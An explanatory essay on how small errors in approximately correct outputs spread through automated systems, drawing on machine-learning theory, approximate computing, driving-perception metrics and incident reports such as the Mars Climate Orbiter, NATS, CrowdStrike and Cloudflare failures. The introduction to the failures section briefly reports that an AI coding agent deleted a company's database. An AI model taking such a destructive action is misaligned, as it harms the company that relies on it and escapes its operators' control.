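# Approximately correct outputs as inputs to machines: how small errors spread through automated systems

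## The question and the terms it needs

Many computer systems produce outputs that are approximately correct, meaning near the right answer or right in most cases, with no guarantee for any single output. Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), speech recognisers and image classifiers all work this way. A person may read the output and decide what to do with it, or another program may take it as input and act on it immediately. The question is whether an error rate that is acceptable when a person reads the output is also safe when a program acts on it.

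An invented example shows why the answer might be no. A company uses a language model to read 10,000 supplier invoices a month and copy out the amount due on each. The model gets 1% of the amounts wrong, or 100 a month. If a clerk compares each amount with the scanned invoice and catches 90% of the errors, the company makes 10 wrong payments a month. If the accounting program posts the amounts directly, the company makes all 100.

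The model has the same accuracy, 99%, in both arrangements. The difference lies in the consumer, meaning the person or program that receives an output and acts on it. Let N be the number of outputs, p the error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong by the task's own standard) and d the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reader or a check stops or repairs). The number of wrong outputs that take effect is then

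N × p × (1 − d).

With the clerk, the expected number of wrong payments is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. With direct posting, d is zero and the expected number is 100. To get back to 10 without the clerk, the company would need a model with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of its current model's rate. The expected number of wrong payments therefore depends on how many errors are caught as well as on the model's accuracy. Whether the clerk is worth the wages also depends on how much each wrong payment costs.

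### Three meanings of "approximately correct"

The example treats each amount as either right or wrong. People use "approximately correct" in at least three senses: close in value, right most of the time, and right in substance though not in wording.

In everyday use, "approximately correct" means close to the true value. A thermometer that shows 20.1 degrees when the temperature is 20.0 is approximately correct, with an error of 0.1 degrees.

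"Right most of the time" has a precise version in the theory of machine learning. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked when a machine can learn to recognise a concept from examples. In his model, the learning procedure draws random examples in their natural proportions and produces a program that recognises further cases. He set two limits, both governed by an adjustable number h. The procedure must succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and when it succeeds, the program may miss at most 1/h of the genuine examples that nature supplies. With h = 100, the procedure has at least a 99% chance of producing a program that misses no more than 1% of them. (Valiant's basic definition allows no false positives, though he notes that it extends to errors in both directions.) In the later name for this idea, "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the chance that learning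 fails and "approximately" to the share of cases that a successfully learned program still gets wrong.

That definition doesn't require wrong answers to be close to the right ones or spread evenly across inputs. If one supplier sends 1% of the invoices and the model misreads only those, the model is still right 99% of the time. The software engineer Mary Shaw applies the phrase to generative AI in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026). She describes the results as sophisticated predictions and says any assurance about them can only be a statement of probability.

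It is possible to state closeness and frequency together. The computer scientist Martin Rinard works on programs that save time or energy by skipping part of a computation. For these, Rinard (2012), in *Obtaining and Reasoning About Good Enough Software*, uses guarantees of the form

Pr(e > b) < p,

where e is the inaccuracy of a result, b is the largest inaccuracy that the user will accept, and p is a ceiling on the probability of exceeding it. A claim that a result is "approximately correct" is incomplete until someone has supplied both b and p. If the task's standard counts a result as wrong when it is off by more than b, Rinard's p is an upper limit on the error rate in the invoice calculation.

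An account number shows why b matters. Suppose the right number is 40718823 and the model returns 40718824. The two differ by only a few millionths of one per cent, but the second belongs to a stranger or to nobody. The only acceptable b is therefore zero, however close the wrong number is in value.

With a drug dose, closeness matters a great deal. Suppose the right dose is 5 mg, and one program always suggests 5.05 mg while another suggests 5 mg in 99 cases out of 100 and 50 mg in the other. The first program is never exactly right, but for most drugs it is arguably safer, because it is always close and the second program sometimes suggests ten times the right dose.

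A summary's error can't be measured as a numerical distance from the right answer, so the test is whether the summary preserves the substance of the original. A summary can pass while sharing hardly a phrase with the original. One that copies a medical record word for word but drops the "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" is seriously wrong. Whether preserving the substance is enough also depends on who or what uses the output. A nurse reads "5,000 micrograms" and "5 mg" as the same dose, but a program that takes only the number and assumes milligrams will read "5,000 micrograms" as a dose a thousand times too large.

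### The argument in six premises

The case against handing approximately correct outputs to programs can be set out as follows.

1. Outputs are wrong at some rate.
2. A human reader stops or repairs many of the wrong ones.
3. A program acts on what it receives without judging whether it is true.
4. The program's response can be out of proportion to the error in its input.
5. Later components build on the result, so errors accumulate or grow.
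6. Those later components do not notice that anything is wrong.

Conclusion: an error rate that is tolerable for a reader may be intolerable for a program.

The tenfold difference in the invoice example is a difference in how many errors take effect, and it depends only on the claims about the error rate, the reader and the program that does not judge its input. The claim about disproportion concerns how much harm a single error does. An amount that is two euros too high, for example, might exceed the limit above which the accounting program suspends all payments to the supplier. The claims about later components concern how far the harm travels. The wrong amount enters the ledger, a forecasting program uses the ledger to predict how much cash the company will have, and a treasury program arranges a loan based on the forecast. Neither program goes back to the scanned invoice. A critic could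 reject the claim that errors grow along the way and still accept the conclusion, because the loss of the reader may be enough to support it.

Meyer (2025) made a similar argument about program code in *AI for software engineering*. He argues that a statistically good answer is good enough in translation and image analysis, because the alternative to an imperfect translation may be no understanding at all, and the alternative to an imperfect reading of an X-ray is a human expert who also makes mistakes. Professional software is different, in his view, because a program is useful only if it is correct or very nearly so. He adds that companies have long given programmers slightly incorrect descriptions of what a system should do and relied on their common sense to correct them. Code that an AI tool generates from the same description will do what the description states, "rightly or wrongly".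 Because software consists of many modules, he says, the errors compound. He exempts casual software, such as a demonstration for investors, because its builder can avoid the inputs that make it crash.

Shaw reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice. Developers seldom aim for perfection and instead work towards what she calls "sufficient correctness", since handling or even ignoring a failure often costs less than preventing it. She uses two axes to separate applications for which "good enough" will do from those that need something closer to correctness. The axes are the severity of the consequences of failure and the degree of automation, which she equates with a lower chance that a human observer will notice a developing problem and intervene. Applications further along both axes require more confidence. She also warns that successful products tend to acquire new responsibilities.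 For example, the company might buy the invoice model as an aid for the clerk, find that it works well, and reassign the clerk. The model would then have to meet a higher standard with the same error rate.

The conclusion includes the word "may" because programs differ in how much error they can tolerate. Rinard proposes judging software as acceptable or unacceptable instead of correct or incorrect. He reports that programs usually contain both critical regions, which must be close to perfect, and forgiving regions, which tolerate significant changes. He suggests that developers who believe any deviation is fatal remember the dramatic cases and overlook the many small errors that nobody saw. His position does not contradict the argument, but it means the argument has to be made for a particular output and a particular consumer, not for software in general.

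### Pipelines, agents and kinds of error

A pipeline is a sequence of components, each of which takes an earlier one's output as its input. The scanner, the model, the accounting program and the bank's payment system form a pipeline, and its designer chose their order in advance.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, choosing their order as it goes. It can call tools, which are other programs such as a search engine or a database. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write this process as a loop in *RITE*, a test of agents that answer e-commerce queries. At step t, the agent A has the user's query q, a set of tools T and a history h(t) of everything that has happened so far. It uses these to select an action, a(t) = A(q, h(t), T). The environment E carries out the action and returns an observation, o(t) = E(a(t)). The loop adds the action and the observation to the history,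 and the next step begins.

That last operation does not check whether the observation is true. A wrong price from a database enters the history just as a correct one would, and every later action depends on the history. The agent can try to correct the error by calling the tool again or looking for a second source, but something has to prompt it to do so. This is why it matters whether an error produces a visible sign.

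A loud error stops the process or raises an alarm. If the invoice model returns "illegible" in a field that must hold a number, the accounting program rejects the record and somebody looks into it. A silent error, such as 1,520.00 for an invoice of 1,250.00, looks valid and raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues define a silent error as an output that differs from the correct result in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, has the required format and comes with no signal of failure. In their example, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. While developers are building the agent, a profile tool labels this user's interest "local sports". After an update that gives too much weight to one word, it returns "blockchain". Both are legitimate labels, so a format check, which tests only whether an output has the required structure,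 passes either one. Catching the error requires a content check, which tests the value itself against a source or a rule.

Silent errors can come from the software that runs a language model and delivers its answers to users, as well as from the model itself. *Ekka* (2026) examines silent errors in such software. In one case, a defect in vLLM, a widely used example, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on a standard benchmark. The software kept accepting requests and returning answers without an error message or warning.

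A loud error can also become silent before it reaches the person who needs to know about it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an agent system in daily use, describes an automatic audit that counted only the checks with the status "fail". Some checks had crashed and had the status "error" instead, so the audit missed them and reported that every condition held. Whether an error is loud thus depends partly on the components between its origin and its consumer. According to the study, that consumer is often another language model prompt in agent systems, so a garbled error message can lead the model to invent text based on it.

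Engineers of dependable systems use three terms for what people ordinarily call an error: fault, error and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the invoice pipeline, a stain across a digit on the scan is a fault, and the wrong amount waiting in the payment queue is an error. The payment service fails when the bank transfers that amount.

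These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the model alone, handing over the wrong amount is already a failure, and the accounting program receives it as an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation the same way. An error inside component A reaches the service that A delivers, so A fails, and component B receives that failure as an external fault that introduces an error into B. In these terms, a model's "error rate" counts failures, because the wrong outputs have already left the model. Their closest term for a silent error is "unsignaled failure", but they use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which a waiting program can often detect with a time limit.

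Whether an error leads to a failure depends, on their account, on the system's structure and behaviour. The structure may include redundancy, meaning extra components that catch the errors of others, such as the clerk who compares amounts with scans. Behaviour matters because the system may never use the part of its state that contains the error, or may overwrite that part before using it. If the supplier cancels the invoice before the payment date, the wrong amount in the queue does no harm.

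## How a program responds to a slightly wrong input

When a program uses a model's output that nobody has read, the harm from a wrong output depends on what the program does with it. The argument includes two claims about this: that a program acts on its input without judging whether it is true, and that its response can be out of proportion to the error. Both claims are true of only some programs.

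### Sensitivity and the condition number

Sensitivity is how much a consumer's result changes for a given change in its input. If the consumer computes a smooth function f of a single number x, the usual measure is the condition number,

|x · f′(x) / f(x)|,

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. For small errors, it gives the percentage error in the result per 1% of error in the input. A program that converts euros to dollars at a fixed rate has a condition number of 1, so an amount that is 1% too high comes out 1% too high. Taking a square root has a condition number of ½ and halves the error.

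Other functions enlarge it. Suppose a program predicts how many callers a support line will have, counting those on hold and the one being served. In a simple queue with one server and random arrivals, the average number is r/(1 − r), where r is the load, meaning the share of the server's capacity that the arrivals take up. The condition number works out at 1/(1 − r). At half load it is 2, and an estimate of r that is 0.1% too high moves the prediction from 1 caller to 1.002. At a load of 0.99 it is 100, and the same 0.1% moves the prediction from 99 callers to about 110. (The rise is 11% and not 10% because the curve steepens along the way.)

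Slightly larger errors change the output far more. An estimate 1% too high gives 9,999 callers. An estimate 2% too high puts the load above 1, where the queue has no stable average, and the formula returns about −103. A check for negative numbers would catch the −103 but not the 9,999. A designer who tested the program only at half load would have seen small input errors cause only small output errors.

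The condition number describes only one point, so a guarantee for a whole range of inputs needs something like Lipschitz continuity. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) describes this property, which requires the output to change at most linearly with the input. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope allowed. If it is 3, an input error of 0.1 can change the result by at most 0.3. The queue formula is continuous at every load below 1, but it has no Lipschitz constant over that range because its slope grows without limit as the load approaches 1. Continuity alone is therefore a weak guarantee. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) also points out that a small variation in the input of a continuous function can still cause an unbounded change in the output.

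### Inputs for which nearness means nothing

When a program uses a number as an identifier, as a bank does with an account number, a value close to the correct one is no better than a distant one. The same is true of product codes, file names and database keys.

A single extra character can change what program code does. On a Unix computer, the command "rm -r /home/anna/old" deletes a folder called "old". With a stray space after "anna", the command has two targets, and the first is Anna's entire home folder.

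A comparison with a threshold is an intermediate case, because the input varies smoothly but the output jumps. Suppose an accounting program holds back any payment above €10,000. It pays €9,999 but holds back €10,001, just as it would €90,000. The condition number doesn't help here, because the slope is zero on both sides of the limit and undefined at the limit. Whether an error is likely to change the outcome depends on how far the true value is from the limit compared with the size of a typical error. Reading an amount as €500 too high makes no difference for a €2,000 invoice, but it stops payment of a €9,800 one.

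### Dijkstra and Parnas on discontinuity

Two computer scientists thought that such jumps were typical of software. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why he had resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for missile defence. Traditional engineering, he wrote, deals mostly with analog systems, whose behaviour follows continuous functions. Such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. Engineers could also trust older discrete systems, which had few enough states to test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states but consists largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software is not continuous, has many states and lacks this repetition. Parnas regarded this as a fundamental difference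 that better technology would not remove.

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra (1988) contrasted programs with everyday objects, for which small changes generally have small effects. Pressing a pencil slightly harder makes the line slightly thicker, and a violinist who misplaces a finger slightly plays slightly out of tune. A hammer that suits the smallest and largest nails in a range will also suit those in between, so two trials are enough to test it. But changing a single bit of a program can have the most drastic consequences, and Dijkstra saw "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand". He added that error correction does not essentially change this.

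Dijkstra's claim is right about bits but too sweeping about what they represent. If a program adds 1,250 euros, stored as an ordinary binary number, to a total, flipping the number's lowest bit makes the total wrong by one euro, while flipping a bit thirty places higher makes it wrong by more than a billion. Although both errors change only one bit, the error in euros is a meaningful metric for this program. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* allows for this by measuring distances between the properties that matter to the user instead of between raw values.

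Researchers have also shown how to prove that particular programs are well behaved. According to *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (2014), earlier work provided rules for proving programs continuous and an analysis for verifying a Lipschitz bound, mainly for programs that manipulate numbers. Later work extended the idea to transducers, which are simple machines that turn one string of symbols into another. Dijkstra's forecast that there "never will be" such a metric was wrong for these programs.

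Parnas's version of the argument allows more exceptions. The queue formula is continuous and can still give surprising results, but he also required the engineer to keep every component within its normal operating range, which for a queue would mean well below full load. He also described hybrid systems, which jump between a few operating states and behave continuously within each. The accounting program with its €10,000 limit is much like that, and an engineer could analyse it on each side of the limit. Large programs contain far too many such limits for anyone to do this by hand. The two arguments therefore show that nobody may assume a small error will have a small effect on a program, as one reasonably would with a hammer, until somebody has examined that program. They do not show that every program is fragile.

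### Programs that tolerate approximation

The field of approximate computing depends on programs that tolerate small errors. It aims to save energy by letting hardware make occasional mistakes, for example by lowering a chip's voltage or refreshing its memory less often. Misailovic, Carbin and colleagues name multimedia processing, machine learning and the analysis of large data sets as applications that can often tolerate such mistakes.

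Even applications that can tolerate small errors have parts that cannot. *EnerJ* (Sampson, Dietl and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that draws images. A few wrong pixels may be invisible, but an error in a jump table (a list that determines which instructions run next) can crash the program, and a small error in the format of the image file can make the file unreadable. Rinard calls the parts that tolerate errors forgiving regions and the others critical regions. The EnerJ language, an extension of Java, lets a programmer mark the boundary between them and have the compiler enforce it.

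The programmer labels data that may contain errors as approximate, and all other data counts as precise. Precise data may flow into approximate data, but the compiler rejects any flow in the opposite direction, even when it is indirect. An approximate value may not decide which branch of the program runs next, because a wrong value could then change precise data without being copied into it. It also may not serve as an array index, the number that selects an item from a list. In both cases, a value that is almost correct can be as bad as one that is far off, because it can fall on the wrong side of a threshold or identify the wrong item.

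A program eventually has to store or send its results, so EnerJ lets approximate values enter the precise part of a program through endorsement. The programmer writes "endorse" around an approximate value to certify that the precise part can handle it. Sampson and colleagues prove that without endorsements, approximate data cannot affect precise data. An endorsement makes each such use deliberate and visible in the code but does not test whether the value is right, so the programmer has to make sure it is safe to use.

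The researchers ran nine existing programs on a simulator of hypothetical low-power hardware. The estimated energy savings ranged from 9% to 48%. At the mildest setting, hardware faults caused negligible errors in most programs. At stronger settings, the image renderer and a Monte Carlo calculation lost very little quality, while a Fourier transform and an equation solver lost a good deal.

A barcode reader needed 247 endorsements, and no other program needed more than 63. The barcode reader repeatedly checks whether a pixel is black, and each check turns an approximate value into a yes or a no.

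### Uncertain values and yes-or-no questions

*Uncertain〈T〉* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) proposes a data type that records how wrong a value might be, which EnerJ's labels do not. It also provides some of the best evidence that programs use estimates as if they were exact. A phone's location service returns a position with an error radius. Of the 100 most popular Windows Phone applications, 22 used the location service, and only one, from Pizza Hut, acted on the radius.

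A program might estimate a car's speed from two GPS positions and issue a ticket if the result exceeds 60 mph. Suppose each position is accurate to within 4 metres 95% of the time, which was the best that phones could achieve at the time. The two errors combine to about 5.7 metres (4 × √2), which becomes a speed error of 12.7 mph if the readings are one second apart. A driver whose true speed is 57 mph then has a 32% chance of getting a ticket from random error alone.

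Uncertain〈T〉 represents the speed as a probability distribution instead of a single number. When the program does arithmetic on such values, the software tracks how their errors combine. A comparison such as "speed > 60" yields a probability, and the programmer decides how high it must be before the program acts. If the program has to choose between praising a walker for speed and urging the walker on, for example, it can refrain from both when the evidence is too weak either way.

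In another of their tests, a neural network estimated how sharply brightness changes at each point of an image. Its average error was 3.4%, but when a program reported an edge wherever the estimate exceeded 0.1, 36% of the reported edges were false. Requiring 80% confidence cut that share to 1%, but the program then missed 29% of the real edges. Uncertain〈T〉 lets the programmer choose how to balance false alarms against misses, though it doesn't remove the trade-off. It also requires the distribution of the errors, which Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge not every machine-learning technique provides.

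### A language model as the consumer

A language model seems less prone to these problems, because it can interpret an input that would stop an ordinary program. It may well read "5,000 micrograms" as 5 mg, as a nurse would. The claim that programs act without judging their input therefore applies less to a language model than to an accounting program.

The same flexibility can hide an error. *The Crash Was Load-Bearing*, a July 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, argues that conventional data pipelines owed much of their reliability to crashing. If one team renamed a field, the next team's parser (the code that splits a record into its fields) failed, and somebody had to repair the connection. A language model that receives the same record processes it without reporting an error. If a customer's service tier is missing, the model may infer one from the customer's spending, and it will be right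 often enough that few people complain.

The post reports no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often models guess in this way. It also notes that a strict parser misses some errors. If "revenue" changes from gross to net while the field keeps its name and format, the parser accepts it too. A model might notice that the figures look odd, and the post recommends giving the model a separate field for reporting such anomalies.

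Guessing is sometimes better than stopping. While adapting the barcode reader, Sampson and colleagues found a step that stopped with an error message whenever it tried to read a pixel outside the image. They changed it to return a white pixel instead, and the reader tolerated faults better. One wrong pixel among thousands matters little to a barcode reader, but a wrong service tier may determine what a customer pays. Whether a guess is better than a crash therefore depends on how the guess is used, and a language model that tolerates errors in its input does not make the next program in the pipeline more tolerant.

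### Scoring errors by their effect on the consumer

Researchers on self-driving cars have gone furthest in measuring how a program responds to errors in its input. In many of these cars, perception software reports nearby objects to a planner, which uses the report to choose a path. Perception scores usually count and average the software's mistakes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) notes that one standard score penalises falsely reporting a car directly ahead about as much as falsely reporting one 30 metres behind. *EPSM* (2025) warns that a system with high scores may still make errors that could lead to severe accidents.

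Philion and colleagues score detection errors by their effect on a planner. They train a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far the two predictions differ. When they showed people scenes where this score and the standard ones disagreed, people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

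However, a large change of path is not necessarily dangerous. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a phantom traffic cone may send a car on a long but harmless detour, while a slight swerve may take it into a real cone. They instead measure how an error shifts the planner's preference between actions. In their example, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide, and a cone stands near the left edge, between 2 and 3 metres from the centre line. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting a cone, 5 to braking hard and none to driving on, so the car should drive on. If the perception software places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, the cone appears to be in the car's way. Driving on then appears to carry a penalty of 10, so the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

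With the same costs, if the software places the cone 5 metres too far to the right, the cone appears near the opposite edge and the car correctly drives on. This larger error does no harm, even though the smaller one causes an emergency stop. Li and Yang call the part of an error that changes the comparison between actions "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

Tests of complete driving systems also suggest that an output's closeness to the correct one is a poor guide to how well the system drives. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared prediction errors on recorded data with results in simulated driving and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the average distance between a planned path and the recorded one does not reliably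 predict how well a system drives. A score combining collisions, staying on the road and progress ranked systems in nearly the same order as the driving tests did (a rank correlation of 0.90), though the comparison covered only eight systems.

Some errors disappear because the planner runs again on new input. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. It notes that replanning can compensate for a mistake, an effect that tests on isolated detections never show.

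A score of this kind depends on the planner as much as on the perception software. Suppose the planner in Li and Yang's example assigned a penalty of 12 to hard braking instead of 5. The car would then drive on even though the cone appeared to be in its way, so the 2-metre error would have no effect. But the car would also drive on if the cone were really there. A program can therefore tolerate wrong inputs because it fails to respond to correct ones, and that kind of tolerance should not count in its favour.

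Whether an output is acceptable depends on both the output and the person or program that uses it, so it has to be established again whenever that user changes. An accuracy figure alone, such as "accurate to within 2 metres" for the perception software or "99% accurate" for the invoice model, therefore cannot show that the output is good enough. Invoice amounts that are good enough for a monthly cash forecast, where small errors in both directions partly cancel, may not be good enough for the program that pays the suppliers.

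## Failures of automated systems that began with slightly wrong data

Some large failures of automated systems began with an input that was nearly right, or even met its own specification, and that no person read before a program used it. Official investigators or the operators have published enough detail about five of these failures to trace the input from its source to the damage. In a sixth, an AI coding agent deleted a company's database.

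Organisations investigate when something has gone badly wrong, but not when a program tolerates a slightly wrong input or rejects it without trouble. Their reports can therefore show how a small error causes great damage, but not how often it does. Three of the operators investigated their own failures. None of the five best-documented failures involved a language model.

### Carrying on with wrong numbers

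NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather and relay signals for a lander. Spinning wheels kept the spacecraft steady. Sunlight pressing on its off-centre solar panel gradually built up momentum in the wheels, so the spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, and the navigators needed to know by how much.

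According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground calculated the push from each thruster firing and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software counted only about 22% of each push. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a plan to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the effect of sunlight and had not told the navigation team.

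Several checks could have exposed the wrong unit. The testers did not use the specification properly, and the board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end. The spacecraft's computer made the same calculation in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch.

For the first four months, the navigators could not use the files because of format errors, so they worked from emails that gave the time of each thruster firing. The format errors were obvious, so engineers fixed them, and the navigators began using the repaired files in April 1999. Within a week they could see that the figures understated the effect of the thrusters.

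The reason for the discrepancy was harder to find because the navigators tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which reveals motion towards or away from Earth but not sideways, and most of the push was sideways. They raised the discrepancy informally and by email instead of using the project's procedure for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved it.

On 15 September 1999, the spacecraft made a course correction that should have brought it within 226 km of Mars at its first closest approach. Over the following week, the navigators' estimate of that distance fell to between 150 and 170 km. An hour before arrival, it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft needed at least 80 km to survive. The team discussed another correction but had not prepared for one. A later calculation with the right units put the closest approach at 57 km. The orbiter either broke up in the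 atmosphere or passed through it into an orbit around the Sun. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the orbiter's cost at $125 million.

The board wrote its report less than four weeks before a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to land. It recommended that the lander's team check the units in all data passing between the two organisations, compare several methods of navigation, and put every concern through the formal procedure.

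### A safe stop that grounded flights

In the UK air traffic control failure of August 2023, by contrast, the software detected a problem and stopped. The company NATS controls air traffic over the UK. Its flight-plan software works out which part of each route lies in UK airspace and prepares that part for the controllers. On the morning of 28 August, the software received a Los Angeles to Paris flight plan that complied with international rules.

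The plan listed waypoints, the named positions that define a route. One was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which shares the code DVL with Deauville in northern France. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added more waypoints, as it routinely does. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what the software did next.

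1. It found the point at which the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point, and would accept only a waypoint that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them.
3. The third candidate was Deauville. The software found the code DVL in the original plan and accepted it, although there it meant Devil's Lake.
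4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

The software was designed to treat such a result as a sign of corrupt data. It disconnected itself so that the data could not reach the controllers. The backup then received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds.

A content check kept a nonsensical route from reaching a controller, but the software could not set that plan aside and process the others. The plan also stayed in the message delivery system's queue, so whenever engineers restored the connection, the software received it and stopped again. NATS acknowledges in its report that the log entry did not identify the plan responsible.

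Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled about 800 an hour in a busy period. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour from 13:00. Its engineers contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. It isolated the plan before anyone understood why it caused trouble.

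The incident caused no safety problems but affected more than 700,000 passengers, and the panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. More than 1,500 flights were cancelled on the day, according to NATS figures in FlightGlobal. NATS immediately began filtering out such plans and corrected the software about three weeks later.

NATS calls the circumstances extremely rare. A flight plan had to combine six attributes to cause the failure, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans without a failure of this kind. However, NATS's design guide described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the manufacturer mistakenly left that logic out of the code. The panel said it would have expected the manufacturer to test the code for this requirement and NATS to check the result.

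The panel and the companies also differed over whether the software should have stopped. NATS argued that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Frequentis Comsoft said that the system must not lose any plan, because later messages amend earlier ones. The panel still concluded that the design should have included something like a quarantine for the offending plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had already stopped the main system.

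One failure in 15 million plans would be an excellent error rate by almost any standard, but when the program had a problem with one flight, it stopped processing all of them. A safety measure produced this disproportion between error and response, which the argument against unread outputs describes.

### Crashes that spread with an update

A program can also stop because it receives input that nobody planned for. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the software files of patterns to look for. These files count as data, so they do not require a new version of the program.

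CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July 2024 to a type of pattern whose definition listed 21 input fields, although the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every pattern of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read that field. On 19 July, the company sent out a pattern that required a particular value there. The program tried to read past the end of its 20-item list, and the computer crashed.

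CrowdStrike's validator had passed the new file because it checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 fields. The automated tests had also missed the mismatch, because all 12 test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the pattern type with one sample pattern but did not run each new pattern through the program that would read it. The fault was in that program, which did not meet the specification that the file met.

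Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024), though the airline was preparing to claim damages and so had a reason to estimate high. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. The company now tests each field with a specific value, releases pattern files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

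Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. Google had added new code to Service Control, a program that checks requests against policies and quotas, and released the code region by region. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the gradual release did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release.

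At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy with unintended blank fields was inserted into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The new code had no error handling for this situation and no feature flag, which is a switch for turning on new code gradually. In a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer, Google judged that a flag would have exposed the fault before the code reached customers.

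Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed an emergency switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News. Google's early summary, in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), said the incident lasted three hours. GitLab's *Incident Review* records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to GitLab's software-development service, which depended on Google's services. Google later committed to handling missing values safely and putting new Service Control code behind flags. It also committed to spreading out restarts, because the restarting programs had overloaded the database.

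Both companies took more care with code than with the data it read. Google released its code gradually but let a policy reach every region within seconds. CrowdStrike tested its program extensively, including through Microsoft's certification, but sent out pattern files much more quickly. Its report stresses that the pattern files are "configuration data" and not code. That was correct, but the distinction did not protect the computers, because a program's behaviour depends on both.

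In these two failures, the same input went to many machines at once and each failed for the same reason, whereas the error in the Mars orbiter's course grew from one component to the next.

### One file and two versions of a program

Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites. Its failure on 18 November 2025 resembled an experiment, because two versions of a program received the same bad file and responded differently.

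Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a person or from an automated program (a bot). The model needs a list of features, the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. A database query produced a new list every five minutes, and the company sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables (Cloudflare, 2025). The query for a table's columns specified the table's name but not the database, so it began returning duplicate columns from the underlying tables along with the usual set. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program had room for 200. The duplicates added no new features, but they made the list longer than that limit.

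The newer version of the program checked the length of the list, found it too long and stopped with an error that the code did not handle. Visitors to the websites it served saw an error page. The older version kept running but wrongly gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of genuine visitors, while those who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

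Overall, continuing with wrong data did less harm in this incident than stopping. Cloudflare moved two of its services back to an older version of the program during the incident and reported a smaller impact, although that version had the same problem. But a score of zero produces no error message, so a website that blocked its own customers because of it would have had no message explaining why.

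Even this obvious error was hard to interpret. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce a good list or a bad one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at the same time.

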